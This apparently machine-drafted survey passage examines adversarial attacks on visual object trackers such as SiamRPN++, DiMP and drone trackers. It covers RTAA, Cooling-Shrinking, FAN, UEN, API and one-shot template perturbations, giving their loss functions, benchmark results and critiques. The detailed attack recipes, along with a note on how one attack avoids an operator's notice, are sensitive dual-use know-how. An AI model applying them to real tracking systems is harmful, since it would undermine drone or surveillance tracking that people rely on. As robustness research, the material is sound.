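For each frame, the attack takes the tracker's last box as a stand-in for the truth. Candidates that overlap this box enough count as target, and others count as background. The false class label p_c* simply reverses the presumed correct label p_c. For the box, the attack adds a random offset to the presumed x and y coordinates and multiplies the width and height by a random factor, which gives a false label p_r* in place of p_r. The attack loss is the difference between the errors under the two sets of labels:

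L_adv = Σₙ {[L_c(p_c) − L_c(p_c*)] + λ·[L_r(p_r) − L_r(p_r*)]},

where L_c is the classification loss, L_r is the loss on the box and the sum runs over the candidates.

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives the simplest example. If the tracker gives a true target candidate probability p, the loss is −log p under the correct label and −log(1−p) under the reversed one. Subtracting the second from the first gives log((1−p)/p), which is −2.2 when p is 0.9 and +2.2 when p is 0.1. Raising this difference therefore lowers p, until the tracker classifies a target it had scored highly as background. For candidates labelled as background, the difference is log(p/(1−p)), so the attack raises their scores.

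The paper states that the attack *minimises* L_adv, but its update rule goes up the gradient:

I ← I + (ε/M)·sign(∂L_adv/∂I),

repeated for M iterations with ε set to 10. The update rule must be the correct version, since minimising the loss would bring the predictions closer to the presumed truth.

RTAA starts each new frame with the perturbation from the previous frame and, unlike SPARK, does not discard it every 30 frames. Jia and colleagues give 10 as the maximum change to a pixel, but their published equations do not clip the sum of the inherited and new changes, so the total could exceed that limit.

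The attack takes its labels from the tracker's own last box, so the labels become wrong once that box has drifted. The attack then pushes the tracker away from the drifted box, with no information about where the real target is. This could send the box back to the target, but that must have been rare, given how little the attacked boxes overlapped the targets.

### What RTAA did in its own tests

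Jia and colleagues tested RTAA on two trackers. DaSiamRPN is a variant of SiamRPN trained to ignore similar-looking distractors. RT-MDNet only classifies candidate boxes and keeps updating its classifier during the video, so RTAA had no box loss to attack. On OTB100, average overlap fell from 0.655 to 0.050 for DaSiamRPN and from 0.643 to 0.131 for RT-MDNet. On UAV123, it fell by 95.6 per cent for DaSiamRPN and 84.6 per cent for RT-MDNet.

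The VOT2018 results include random noise of the same maximum size, which is a useful control.

| | Expected average overlap, clean | With random noise | With RTAA | Failure score, clean | Failure score, RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN | 0.380 | 0.223 | 0.097 | 0.272 | 1.447 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.176 | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.567 | 1.611 |

Noise alone reduced DaSiamRPN's expected average overlap by 41 per cent, so the gradient accounts for only part of the 74.5 per cent loss under attack, though it still made a large difference. Accuracy between failures hardly changed, falling from 0.585 to 0.536 for DaSiamRPN, because VOT restarted the tracker on the target after each failure.

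Attacking DaSiamRPN's boxes degraded it more than attacking its class scores, and attacking both degraded it most. Jia and colleagues suggest that RT-MDNet degraded less because it has no box branch to attack. That is plausible, but the trackers also differ in their networks and in whether they update during tracking, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the box branch.

Carrying the perturbation forward also strengthened the attack. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* that frame-by-frame methods such as FGSM miss the connections between frames and struggle to disrupt a tracker for long. This fits FGSM's poor results but fits BIM's less well, since BIM started afresh on each frame and still reduced the AlexNet tracker's precision by 72.1 points. Continuity between frames helps an attack, particularly a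 targeted one, but a strong enough optimiser can defeat a weak tracker without it.

### SPARK and RTAA against the same tracker

*Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that a deep backbone does not protect a Siamese tracker, even though SPARK's untargeted attack had removed only about a third of a ResNet-50 tracker's precision on OTB100. In the paper's tests on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, SPARK lowered precision on OTB100 by 33.3 points, close to the 29.8 that Guo and colleagues had found. RTAA lowered it by 87.8 points, from 90.5 per cent to about 3, and cut the average overlap from 0.695 to 0.038.

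The deeper tracker withstood one attack with a small budget. In the same comparison, two attacks designed for object detectors, which carry nothing from frame to frame, lowered its precision by only 18.2 and 22.6 points.

Why RTAA did so much better than SPARK is less clear. RTAA uses all labelled candidates instead of a pair, attacks the boxes directly and can run more iterations. Jia and colleagues say they used the same settings for the competing methods, but they do not list the resulting mean perturbations. Their ablations show that more iterations and a larger ε both strengthen RTAA, so some of its lead may come from a larger attack budget rather than a better loss.

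This makes RTAA slow. SiamRPN++ ran at 75.3 frames per second on OTB100 without the attack and at 1.8 with it, or about 556 milliseconds per frame. That is far too slow for live video and about three and a half times as long as SPARK took per frame against its ResNet-50 tracker, although the hardware may have differed.

RTAA does not make the tracker lose its target immediately. Jia and colleagues counted a target as lost after five consecutive frames with no overlap between the predicted and true boxes. On average, that took 34 frames on OTB100, 61 on LaSOT and 87 on UAV123, or between one and three seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Attacking only a short run of frames might therefore do much less damage than the full-video scores suggest.

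The 2024 study also extended RTAA to other designs, including the transformer tracker TransT. The attack reduced the average overlap of the discriminative tracker DiMP on OTB100 from 0.686 to 0.064, despite DiMP's online learning.

### Sparse perturbations and attacks from 2025 and 2026

SPARK makes its increments sparse but still changes frames throughout the video. In *Attack Intensity is Target-Related*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present SD-STSAtt, a much sparser method that changes a small set of key pixels in the first frame and leaves all later frames alone, so it is not a frame-by-frame attack. They also find that the change needed to mislead a tracker depends strongly on visual properties of the target, such as its complexity and the number of distinct regions in it. If that holds generally, the average perturbation size over a benchmark depends partly on which objects its videos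 contain.

Other recent attacks have also moved away from repeated optimisation. *Distractors are the Real Enemy (2026)* describes two attacks on SAM 2, a model that outlines a chosen object through a video. One optimises a single perturbation per video, of at most 8 units per colour value, and applies it to all frames in a fixed window. The other changes only the frame in which the user marks the object, by at most 4 units.

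AMGA, an attack by Tian and colleagues, does not use the tracker's gradients. It repeatedly draws a random group of image classifiers, optimises a perturbation against the group and then refines it on a classifier outside the group. It accumulates past gradients to steady the steps and blurs the result slightly to remove fine noise. Tian and colleagues describe applying the perturbed images to the initial frame. On OTB100, which they call OTB2015, SiamRPN++'s precision fell from 84.9 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent under random noise. DiMP's fell from 86.0 to 46.1 per cent. These losses are serious for an attack computed without access to the tracker, but far smaller than RTAA's.

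Objects that look like the target confuse trackers even without an attack. *Saliency-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Visual Trackers (2026)* exploits this by using text descriptions to find regions in several frames that resemble the target in appearance and meaning. Whereas RTAA draws its false boxes at random, this method uses the resemblance to make the tracker worse at distinguishing the target from the background until the box drifts.

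In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the perturbation specific to each frame without optimising it as the frame arrives. Their attack, API, targets drone trackers such as AVTrack and SGLATrack, which are transformers that save computation by skipping some of their layers. In these trackers, a small module, or gate, computes a score g(x) from the current features x and runs the next block only if the score exceeds a threshold τ. API is designed to flip these decisions.

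Their argument rests on the jump at the threshold. Let f_act(x) be the output when the block runs and f_skip(x) the output when it does not. Two inputs on opposite sides of the threshold can be as close together as one likes, at a distance of 2ε, while their outputs still differ by roughly

D = ‖f_act(x) − f_skip(x)‖.

The ratio D/2ε grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed bound relates the change in the output to the change in the input.

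That proves a discontinuity, but it doesn't show that ordinary frames lie near it. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 is easy to flip at a score of 0.501 and may be hard to flip at 0.95. Older trackers have a similar jump. SiamRPN++, for example, switches from one box to another when two candidates' scores cross. Whether the gates are a special weakness depends on how close their scores usually come to the threshold and how much the skipped blocks matter.

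API trains a perturbation generator in advance, keeping the tracker's weights fixed. During the attack, the generator takes each search region and a learned noise pattern and, in one pass, outputs a perturbation concentrated on the parts of the image that most affect the gates. The template is left unchanged. Liang and colleagues report that API reduces precision more than attacks on the tracker's output do, runs faster, and changes the image less visibly.

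## Trained generators that cool the score map and shrink the box

A perturbation generator, such as the one in API, is fast because the attacker does the optimisation in advance. A gradient attack searches for a new perturbation E on every frame X, and each iteration runs the tracker forwards and then backwards. A generator g with weights θ moves this work into training, where the attacker solves one larger problem:

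A gradient attack searches for a new perturbation E on every frame X, and each iteration runs the tracker forwards and then backwards. A generator g with weights θ moves this work into training, where the attacker solves one larger problem:

choose θ to minimise the average of loss(X + g_θ(X)) over many training frames.

Training the generator takes hours, but the attacker does it only once. A gradient attack can run another iteration if the target's score is still high, whereas the generator produces its output in a single pass and cannot refine it, often for an object that was not in its training data.

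Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking*, measured how much time this saves. Against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, the iterative attack BIM took 1,249 milliseconds per frame, and their generator, UEN, took 2.25. Against an AlexNet tracker, BIM took 99 milliseconds, but UEN's time did not change because its computation does not involve the tracker after training.

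### The Cooling-Shrinking Attack

Yan and colleagues trained one generator for search regions and another for templates. Both are U-Nets, which reduce an image to a small grid of features and then expand that grid into a full-size image. The search-region generator works at 512 by 512 pixels, so the attack enlarges each 255-pixel crop first and shrinks the output afterwards.

The training videos come from GOT-10k and cover more than 500 object classes. Each training step uses a template and up to 15 search regions from the same video, cropped around the target's true box in the previous frame. SiamRPN++ processes clean and perturbed versions of these crops, and training updates only the generator's weights.

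SiamRPN++ gives every candidate two raw scores, f₊ for target and f₋ for background, and converts them into a confidence:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(f₊ − f₋))).

Yan and colleagues first run the tracker on the clean search region and build a mask from every candidate whose confidence reaches a threshold. These candidates are where the tracker would probably have found the target, and the two attack losses count only them. The attacker needs the mask only during training.

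**Cooling loss.** This loss lowers the confidence of the masked candidates:

L_C = (1/N) Σ max(f₊ − f₋, −5).

Suppose a candidate on the target has f₊ = 3 and f₋ = −1, which gives a difference of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. If the perturbation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the difference is −3 and the confidence falls to 0.05. The margin of −5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.007. Once a candidate's difference is below −5, making the perturbation stronger there no longer lowers the loss.

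**Shrinking loss.** This loss lowers d_w and d_h, the regression numbers that set the box's width and height:

L_S = (1/N) Σ [max(d_w, −5) + max(d_h, −5)].

The margin of −5 is so low that it hardly matters here, because a box at that value would be less than 1 per cent as wide as its anchor.

A third loss, L₂, measures the size of the perturbation and keeps it faint. The total is

L = 0.1·L_C + 1·L_S + 500·L₂.

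The large weight on L₂ presumably compensates for how small pixel differences are. Many earlier generators were also trained against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones. Yan and colleagues omitted the discriminator, arguing that L₂ already limits the perturbation and that two competing networks are hard to train together. They report no scores for a version with one.

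Unlike SPARK, the cooling loss does not raise the score of any rival box, so in the SiamRPN++ sample program the bonus for central candidates decides which box is chosen. A central candidate cooled to a raw score of 0.007 still has a final score of 0.44, and a candidate at the edge needs a raw score of 0.79 to beat it. On a plain background, cooling alone may therefore leave the box roughly where it was until the target moves away.

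### How the box and the search region shrink together

If the attack lowers the logarithms of the box's width and height by 0.1 in every frame, each side shrinks to exp(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of its previous length. After ten frames, each side is exp(−1), or about 37 per cent, of its original length, so a box of 60 by 40 pixels becomes about 22 by 15. The search region shrinks in proportion, from 200 pixels wide to about 74, so the target's centre can fall outside it with a centre error of about 37 pixels instead of 100.

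This calculation assumes that the tracker fully adopts each new size, but the sample program blends the new size with the old one. If the winning candidate scores 0.9, each side shrinks by about 3.4 per cent per frame instead of 9.5, and the box has 71 per cent of its original width after ten frames. The minimum side of 10 pixels eventually stops the shrinking.

The blending also makes the two losses conflict. The tracker weights the new size in proportion to the winning candidate's score, so if the attack cools that score to 0.1, the box shrinks by only 0.4 per cent per frame. The box shrinks fastest when the winning candidate is small and has a high score.

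The tracker's zoom also makes the attack harder, because the real target looks larger in the resized crop as the search region shrinks. If the box has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original width, the target is 2.7 times as wide as the box, and an undisturbed tracker would start to enlarge the box again. The generator has to suppress that correction on crops unlike those in its training, which were all scaled to the target's true size. It can sometimes do so, as in one video that Yan and colleagues show, where the predicted box shrinks while the car it should follow grows larger.

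### What the attack did to SiamRPN++

The table shows Yan and colleagues' main results. A stronger attack lowers every score except the VOT2018 failure score, which it raises.

| | Clean | Search regions attacked | Template attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 success | 0.696 | 0.349 | 0.527 | 0.324 |
| OTB100 precision | 91.4% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| LaSOT success | 0.496 | 0.180 | 0.393 | 0.168 |
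| VOT2018 expected average overlap | 0.414 | 0.073 | 0.123 | 0.073 |
| VOT2018 failure score | 0.234 | 2.074 | 1.147 | 2.013 |

Attacking the search regions halved success on OTB100 and cut it by 64 per cent on LaSOT's longer videos. The template attack, which changes one image before tracking starts, did less damage. Adding a template attack to the search-region attack made little difference, but Yan and colleagues used the search-region generator for both images in that test, not their specialised template generator.

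The attack took less than 9 milliseconds per search region and less than 3 milliseconds for the template, which it perturbs once per video. RTAA did far more damage to SiamRPN++ on OTB100 but took roughly 60 times as long per frame, although the hardware may have differed. Yan and colleagues' generator caused much smaller performance losses when used unchanged on DiMP and two versions of DaSiamRPN.

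Yan and colleagues also compared the perturbation with four kinds of random noise. On an example search region, their attack changed each colour value by 0.98 units on average, while the noise changed it by between 12.72 and 37.47. The attack reduced OTB100 success to 0.349, and the noise reduced it to between 0.389 and 0.553. Yan and colleagues say their perturbation causes a much larger drop, but the two strongest kinds of noise came within 0.04 of its score. The better argument for the attack is that it did slightly more damage than those two with a change about 26 to 38 times smaller. A test with noise of the same size would have shown how much of the damage depends on the learned pattern.

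### The shrinking loss helps only in search regions

Yan and colleagues trained each attack with and without the shrinking loss. The table gives the tracker's success scores under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| | OTB100, cooling only | OTB100, cooling and shrinking | LaSOT, cooling only | LaSOT, cooling and shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search regions | 0.506 | 0.349 | 0.334 | 0.180 |
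| Template | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.393 | 0.441 |
| Both | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.343 | 0.168 |

The shrinking loss made the search-region attack much stronger and the template attack slightly weaker. The template result of 0.527 in the main table therefore comes from a generator trained without that loss, even though the attack is named for both cooling and shrinking.

Yan and colleagues explain that cooling is already hard for a template generator, because one change to the template has to affect every later frame, and that adding the shrinking goal interferes with training. A search-region generator, by contrast, can shrink the box a little more in each frame, and the tracker carries the error forward. The ablation does not test the shrinking loss alone, so it does not show how much cooling contributes when shrinking is present.

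### FAN heats the background

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) presents the Fast Attack Network (FAN), a generator trained against SiamFC. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, and FAN takes about 10 milliseconds per example. Unlike the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, FAN uses a discriminator.

SiamFC predicts no box shape that a generator could shrink directly, so FAN's untargeted version attacks the score map with a drift loss. Let s_c be the highest score in the centre of the map, where the target should be, and s_o the highest score elsewhere. The main part of the loss is

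L_score = log(1 + exp(−s_c)) − log(1 + exp(s_o)).

A smaller term, L_dist, falls as the two peaks move apart, and the total loss is L_drift = L_dist + 10·L_score. Because a peak's position jumps from cell to cell, L_dist gives no ordinary gradient unless the code uses a smoother substitute for the position.

The stated aim is to make the outer peak higher than the central one, but the printed formula rewards the generator only for raising the outer peak and slightly penalises it for lowering the central one. With s_c = 4 and s_o = −1, L_score is −0.30. Raising s_o to 3 lowers the loss to −3.03, as intended, but then reducing s_c to 0 raises it to −2.36. FAN's score maps fit this reading of the formula, since they show high scores scattered over a wide area.

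SiamFC penalises large jumps, so FAN relies on small errors that add up over many frames. On OTB100, average overlap fell from 0.53 to 0.15 and precision from 72 to 18 per cent. On VOT2018, the mean number of failures rose from 48 to 246. The perturbed frames had a mean structural similarity of 0.93 on OTB100 and 0.97 on VOT2018. Liang and colleagues also saw the search areas shrink over time, although FAN has no shrinking loss.

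The FAN paper's comparison with gradient attacks is less convincing. On OTB2013, an earlier, smaller version of the benchmark, FGSM and PGD, a close relative of BIM, reduced average overlap by only 3 per cent, against 74 per cent for FAN. PGD also took 3.53 seconds per example. But Chen and colleagues' version of BIM reduced SiamRPN's success on OTB100 from 66.6 to 4.6 per cent. The two experiments used different trackers and different objectives. The FAN experiment adapted the gradient attacks by reversing labels on the score map, while Chen and colleagues had BIM promote a box away from the target. The gradient attacks' poor results in the FAN comparison probably reflect a poor choice of objective more than a weakness of the attacks.

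### FAN's attempt to steer the box

For targeted attacks, FAN replaces the drift loss with an embedded feature loss:

L_embed = ‖φ(q + G(q)) − φ(e)‖₂,

where φ is the tracker's feature network, G is the generator, q is the template or a search region, and e is a chosen image. Liang and colleagues put random noise where the object would be in e. The attack then gives both the template and the chosen part of the scene features like those of this noise, so that the tracker matches them to each other. This means that the attacker must alter the template as well as the later frames. The perturbations were also visibly stronger than in the untargeted attack.

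On OTB100, the box came within 20 pixels of the chosen path in 42 per cent of frames. The paper's abstract calls this a "40% drop rate" relative to the unattacked tracker's 71 per cent precision along the real path. For a targeted attack, this drop measures how far the attack fell short of the tracker's normal precision.

Even the 42 per cent is hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues describe the chosen path as the opposite of the target's real path, but their formula sets each point at

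p_t = 2c_{t−1} − c_t,

where c_t is the target's true centre. The distance between p_t and the true centre is only twice the distance that the target moves in one frame. If the target moves less than 10 pixels per frame, a tracker that follows it perfectly also scores a hit on the "opposite" path. The formula may be a misprint for a path that adds up the reversed movements. If it is correct, the result says little about FAN's ability to steer a tracker.

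### Stronger generators and drone trackers

UEN came closer to doing as much damage as RTAA. Its untargeted loss lowers the scores of five candidates on the target and raises the scores of five candidates as far away as possible, usually in a corner. On OTB100, UEN reduced the success of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 from 69.6 to 8.9 per cent, while BIM reduced it to 33.7. When Chen and colleagues trained UEN against DiMP, DiMP's confidence fell to almost zero. UEN can change a colour value by up to 16 units, and Chen and colleagues do not report the average change, so a larger perturbation may explain part of its lead over the Cooling-Shrinking Attack.

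UEN can also steer the box. Its targeted version has eight output branches, which move the box left, right, up or down, or make it wider, narrower, taller or shorter. The attacker combines their outputs over successive frames. Against the ResNet-50 tracker on OTB100, the box was within 10 pixels of the chosen path in 37.6 per cent of frames and within 15 pixels in 55.7 per cent. For SiamRPN with AlexNet, the figures were 35.6 and 86.9 per cent. The path moved in steps of 15 pixels, so in many of the extra frames counted at the 15-pixel threshold, the box may have been one step behind.

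Fu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Ad2Attack*, designed a generator for drone trackers. Instead of adding a perturbation to the full-size search region, Ad2Attack reduces the region and rebuilds it with a network that adds adversarial detail each time it doubles the size. The number of doublings depends on the share Q of the frame that the search region covered in the previous frame:

n = ⌊√(255·Q)⌋.

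In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a search region 200 pixels wide gives n = 3, so the attack reduces it by a factor of eight. A region 100 pixels wide gives n = 1 and a factor of two, which preserves more detail for small targets.

The losses resemble those of the Cooling-Shrinking Attack, with extra terms that raise background scores and push the box's centre away. Fu and colleagues trained the generator against SiamRPN++ and reduced that tracker's average success over three drone benchmarks from 0.583 to 0.354. An ablation on another tracker, SiamAPN, shows that the loss of detail does little by itself. Ordinary reduction and enlargement lowered success on one benchmark from 0.516 to 0.503, while the full attack lowered it to 0.170. The attack ran at 72 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer suited to drones.

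Liang and colleagues, who developed API (a different group from FAN's), later retrained several of these attacks against AVTrack. The table shows results on DTB70, a benchmark of 70 drone videos. The speeds include the tracker's running time.

| Attack on AVTrack | Success | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 79.5 |
| Cooling-Shrinking | 47.6% | 17.0 |
| Ad2Attack | 48.4% | 49.7 |
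| RTAA | 12.4% | 4.6 |
| API | 8.2% | 62.5 |

The two older generators did only moderate damage, even after retraining. The Cooling-Shrinking Attack added about 46 milliseconds per frame, compared with the 9 that Yan and colleagues reported, perhaps because the two groups implemented or timed it differently. API was faster and more damaging than RTAA, so a generator can be stronger than a frame-by-frame attack.

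API's developers tested whether the attack works by flipping AVTrack's gates. When they kept the perturbed frames but restored the gate decisions from the clean video, success on DTB70 recovered from 8.2 to 50.4 per cent. They also ran clean frames with the gate decisions from the attack, and success fell from 65.0 to 37.0 per cent. The gates are therefore a weakness of AVTrack, but wrong gate decisions alone do not reproduce the attack's full effect.

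In the training ablations, removing the gate loss weakened the attack, but it still reduced success to 35.9 per cent. With the gate loss kept at a weight of 0.1, the attack had no effect and success stayed at 65.6 per cent. A weak gate loss should not be worse than none, so either the training is unstable or one of the results is wrong.

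## Attacks computed once from the first frame

The Cooling-Shrinking Attack's trained generator is fast, but it must process every search region. An attacker can avoid this by computing the perturbation once, from the first frame. Researchers use "one-shot" for two different designs. One alters only the template and leaves all later frames clean. The other leaves the template clean but uses it to compute a single perturbation, which the attacker adds to every later search region.

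An attacker who alters only the template needs access to one frame, but must know which object the user will mark and change the frame before the tracker reads it. After that, the attacker cannot adjust the attack as the video develops.

Adding one perturbation to every search region saves computation but requires control of the video stream throughout the attack. The perturbation is a fixed 255-by-255-pixel pattern that must line up with the search region, so the attacker must also know the tracker's last box or run a copy of the tracker to predict it.

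### Optimising the template

In *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first one-shot attack on a tracker. Their white-box attack replaces the original template z with an altered template z*, chosen to minimise a loss without changing any colour value by more than 16 units.

No later frame exists yet, so the attack simulates tracking inside the first one. It takes a search region twice the target's size around the target, runs the tracker on it and ranks the candidates by confidence. If f(z*, xᵢ) is the confidence of candidate xᵢ, the batch confidence loss is

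L₁ = Σ(ranks 1 to 45) f(z*, xᵢ) − Σ(ranks 90 to 135) f(z*, xᵢ).

Minimising L₁ lowers the scores of the best candidates and raises those of mediocre ones. The attack works on batches of candidates because many anchors produce nearly the same box, so if it promoted only the runner-up, the tracker would probably still put its box on the target. It promotes mediocre candidates rather than distant ones because the tracker's penalty on jumps would cancel much of the distant candidates' gain.

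The feature loss ignores candidates and pushes the template's features away from their clean values:

L₂ = −Σⱼ ‖φⱼ(z*) − φⱼ(z)‖₂,

where φⱼ is channel j of the feature grid.

Chen and colleagues then weight the terms within each loss. They call these weightings "attention", but they have nothing to do with the attention layers of a transformer. In L₁, each of the top 45 candidates receives the weight

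wᵢ = 1/(0.5 + 1.5·tanh(0.2·dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is its distance from the top candidate. The weight is 2 at distance 0, about 0.6 at distance 5 and never below 0.5, so the attack works hardest on candidates beside the winner. In L₂, channel j receives

w′ⱼ = 1/(2 − tanh(20·(mⱼ − m_min))),

where mⱼ is the channel's average activation on the clean template and m_min is the lowest average of any channel. The weight rises from 0.5 for the least active channel to almost 1 for strongly active ones, which presumably carry more information about this particular target.

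The total loss is α·L₁ + L₂, with α between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on the tracker. The attack takes up to 100 gradient steps, but stops early if the top candidate is one that originally ranked below 45th. This test does not check where that candidate's box lies, so the attack can stop while the box is still on the target.

### What an altered template did to five Siamese trackers

Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. The table shows precision on OTB100 and LaSOT and average overlap on GOT-10k.

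| Tracker | OTB100, clean | OTB100, random noise | OTB100, attacked | LaSOT, clean → attacked | GOT-10k, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5% | 73.4% | 27.1% | 34.4 → 12.0% | 53.8 → 34.6% |
| SiamRPN | 87.6% | 83.1% | 27.8% | 42.4 → 10.8% | 60.8 → 31.2% |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 33.7% | 50.2 → 12.2% | 65.1 → 31.2% |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 86.4% | 80.7% | 35.3% | 45.5 → 11.4% | 64.1 → 39.4% |
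| SiamMask | 83.7% | 83.6% | 65.0% | 46.3 → 34.3% | 64.4 → 55.6% |

The attack lowered the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100 by 57.7 points. SPARK, which altered frames throughout the video, had lowered a similar tracker's precision by 29.8 points. An attacker can therefore do serious damage with one frame. The comparison doesn't show that the template is the weaker point, though, because SPARK's changes were much fainter, averaging one or two units per colour value.

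The template-only version of the Cooling-Shrinking Attack left SiamRPN++ with 71.3 per cent precision, and Yan and colleagues concluded that faint noise on the initial template has little effect on the tracker. Chen and colleagues optimise for each target separately and allow fairly large changes. Either difference could explain their stronger result.

SiamMask, which predicts the target's outline as well as its bounding box, showed the smallest drop in performance. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to outline objects pixel by pixel made its features more robust. Any such protection is limited, because a perturbation that Nakka and Salzmann computed on SiamRPN++ reduced SiamMask's OTB100 precision from 84.0 to 20.6 per cent when added to its search regions.

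Chen and colleagues also call SiamFC robust, but its robustness depends on the measure. On OTB100, it lost 44 per cent of its success score, compared with 69 per cent for SiamRPN, but it lost 65 per cent of its precision, compared with 68 per cent for SiamRPN. The GOT-10k results may contain a copying error, because SiamRPN and SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 have identical scores under attack on both reported measures.

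### Why the damage lasts

A Siamese tracker computes the template's features once and compares every later search region with them. In SiamFC the effect is easy to write down. If φ(x) is the feature grid of some part of a later frame and Δ is the change that the attack made to the template's features, the score there is

φ(x)·φ(z*) = φ(x)·φ(z) + φ(x)·Δ.

The first term is the clean score. The second is added to the score at every position in every later frame, even though the attacker modified none of those frames. If Δ points against the target's features, it lowers the target's score as long as the target looks roughly as it did at the start. Once the predicted box has drifted far enough, the search region no longer contains the target, and the tracker can't recover because it places each new search region around its last predicted box.

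A perturbation on the template always covers the same image, so it does not lose its effect over time as the reused perturbations did in SPARK's pilot study.

The attack must still work on later frames that were not used to compute it. The ablation on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 suggests that damaging the template's features is enough to achieve this.

| Loss used on OTB100 | Precision under attack |
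|---|---|
| Batch confidence loss | 38.8% |
| Batch confidence loss, weighted | 37.1% |
| Feature loss | 38.7% |
| Feature loss, weighted | 34.3% |
| Both, unweighted | 37.5% |
| Both, weighted | 33.7% |

The weighted feature loss doesn't use the scores of a search region, but on its own it comes within 0.6 points of the full attack. The elaborate choice of candidates therefore adds very little. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread over their five runs, so the 0.6-point difference could be due to chance.

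All of this assumes that the tracker keeps its first template. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026) still treats comparison with a template as central to tracking, but it describes STARK and MixFormer as trackers that update their stored templates from confident predictions. Chen and colleagues left out trackers that update themselves, claiming, without testing it, that a bad update would make them even easier to attack.

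### A generator for the template

Optimising the template for up to 100 steps may take too long if tracking starts immediately. *Only Once Attack* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a generator to perturb the template in one pass. The generator is a U-Net, like those in Cooling-Shrinking, and it perturbs only the initial template. It is trained with two losses, one that steers the tracker towards candidates with low scores and one that steers it towards candidates with low IoU. The IoU loss accounts for where the boxes lie, which addresses the weakness in the earlier stopping rule.

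*Only Once Attack* reports a maximum performance drop of 68.7 per cent, which gives little indication of the typical drop. The attack also has a targeted version, built from two basic attacks that offset the box's location or its direction of movement. Zhou and colleagues report that combining them can draw the tracker towards a false target chosen by the attacker. However, because the frames after the first are left clean, the attacker has to choose the direction before tracking starts and cannot change it during tracking.

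### One perturbation for all the search regions

In *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) use a generator that takes the template and outputs a single perturbation in 8 milliseconds. The attacker adds this perturbation to each search region and leaves the tracker's template clean.

In training, the generator receives one template from a GOT-10k video, and its output has to work on several search regions from the same video. This favours a pattern that does not depend on the underlying image content. SPARK's pilot optimised each perturbation for a single frame, without requiring it to work on others.

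Nakka and Salzmann keep the cooling and shrinking losses and add a shift loss that promotes one false candidate t:

L_shift = 0.1·L_cls(t) + 1·L_reg(t).

The first part raises the candidate's confidence, and the second fits its box to a chosen position and size. For untargeted attacks, the false box is 64 by 64 pixels in the resized search region and lies four cells directly below the centre.

For the 60 by 40 pixel target used earlier, four cells are 32 pixels in the resized crop, or about 25 pixels in the frame. If the tracker accepts the false box, it centres the next search region on that box. The attacker adds the same pattern to this region, which again promotes a box 25 pixels further down. After four steps the box has moved about 100 pixels, and a stationary target's centre is at the edge of the search region. The false box is about 50 pixels square in the frame, close to the target's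 size, so the penalty on size changes has little effect.

The table compares results on OTB100 for SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone. The limit ε is the largest permitted change to a colour value, and the time is the average computation time per video.

| Attack | Success, ε = 8 | Precision, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 16 | Precision, ε = 16 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 91% | 69% | 91% | – |
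| Cooling-Shrinking, template and search regions | 33.1% | 48.4% | 34.7% | 51.0% | 4,720 ms |
| One perturbation, no shift loss | 38.7% | 54.0% | 38.8% | 54.9% | 8 ms |
| One perturbation, with shift loss | 14.9% | 18.3% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8 ms |

Nakka and Salzmann present this as a one-shot attack that outperforms one that computes a new perturbation for every frame. But in the third row, without the shift loss, the two attacks have much the same goals, and the single perturbation does slightly less damage. The advantage therefore comes from the shift loss, which could also be used to train a generator that runs on every frame. UEN is such a generator, and with the same limit of 16 units it reduced the same kind of tracker to a success of 8.9 per cent. The result is still striking, because computing the perturbation only once weakens the attack very little.

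In their ablation with ε = 8, lowering only the true candidates' scores left precision at 66.5 per cent, and raising only the false candidate's score left it at 65.8. Doing both reduced it to 23.8. One would expect this because the tracker gives central candidates a bonus. The shrinking loss and the false box's exact shape accounted for the last few points of the drop.

The distance of the false box mattered less. Precision stayed between 17.5 and 20.5 per cent at distances of two to eight cells, but rose to 28.7 per cent at ten cells because the tracker penalised the larger jump more heavily.

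On VOT2018, the attack with ε = 8 reduced the tracker's expected average overlap from 0.340 to 0.017 and raised the number of restarts from 69 to 1,524, even though the attacker reused the perturbation from the first template after each restart.

### Long-term trackers and confident errors

The long-term version of SiamRPN++ that Nakka and Salzmann tested switches to a search region of 850 by 850 pixels when its confidence falls below 0.8. An attack that only lowers the scores can trigger this wider search, which may find the target again. The shift loss instead makes the tracker predict a false box with high confidence, so the tracker does not widen its search.

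The results on VOT2018-LT, a long-term benchmark, fit this explanation. They are reported as F1 scores, which combine the accuracy of the tracker's boxes with how much of the target's visible time they cover. Without an attack, the tracker scored 0.61 at 16.3 frames per second. With ε = 16 and no shift loss, the score fell only to 0.50, but the speed dropped to 6.6 frames per second, a sign that the tracker was often using the large region. With the shift loss, the score fell to 0.08 and the speed stayed at 16.3. An operator watching for low confidence or a sudden slowdown would probably notice only the weaker attack.

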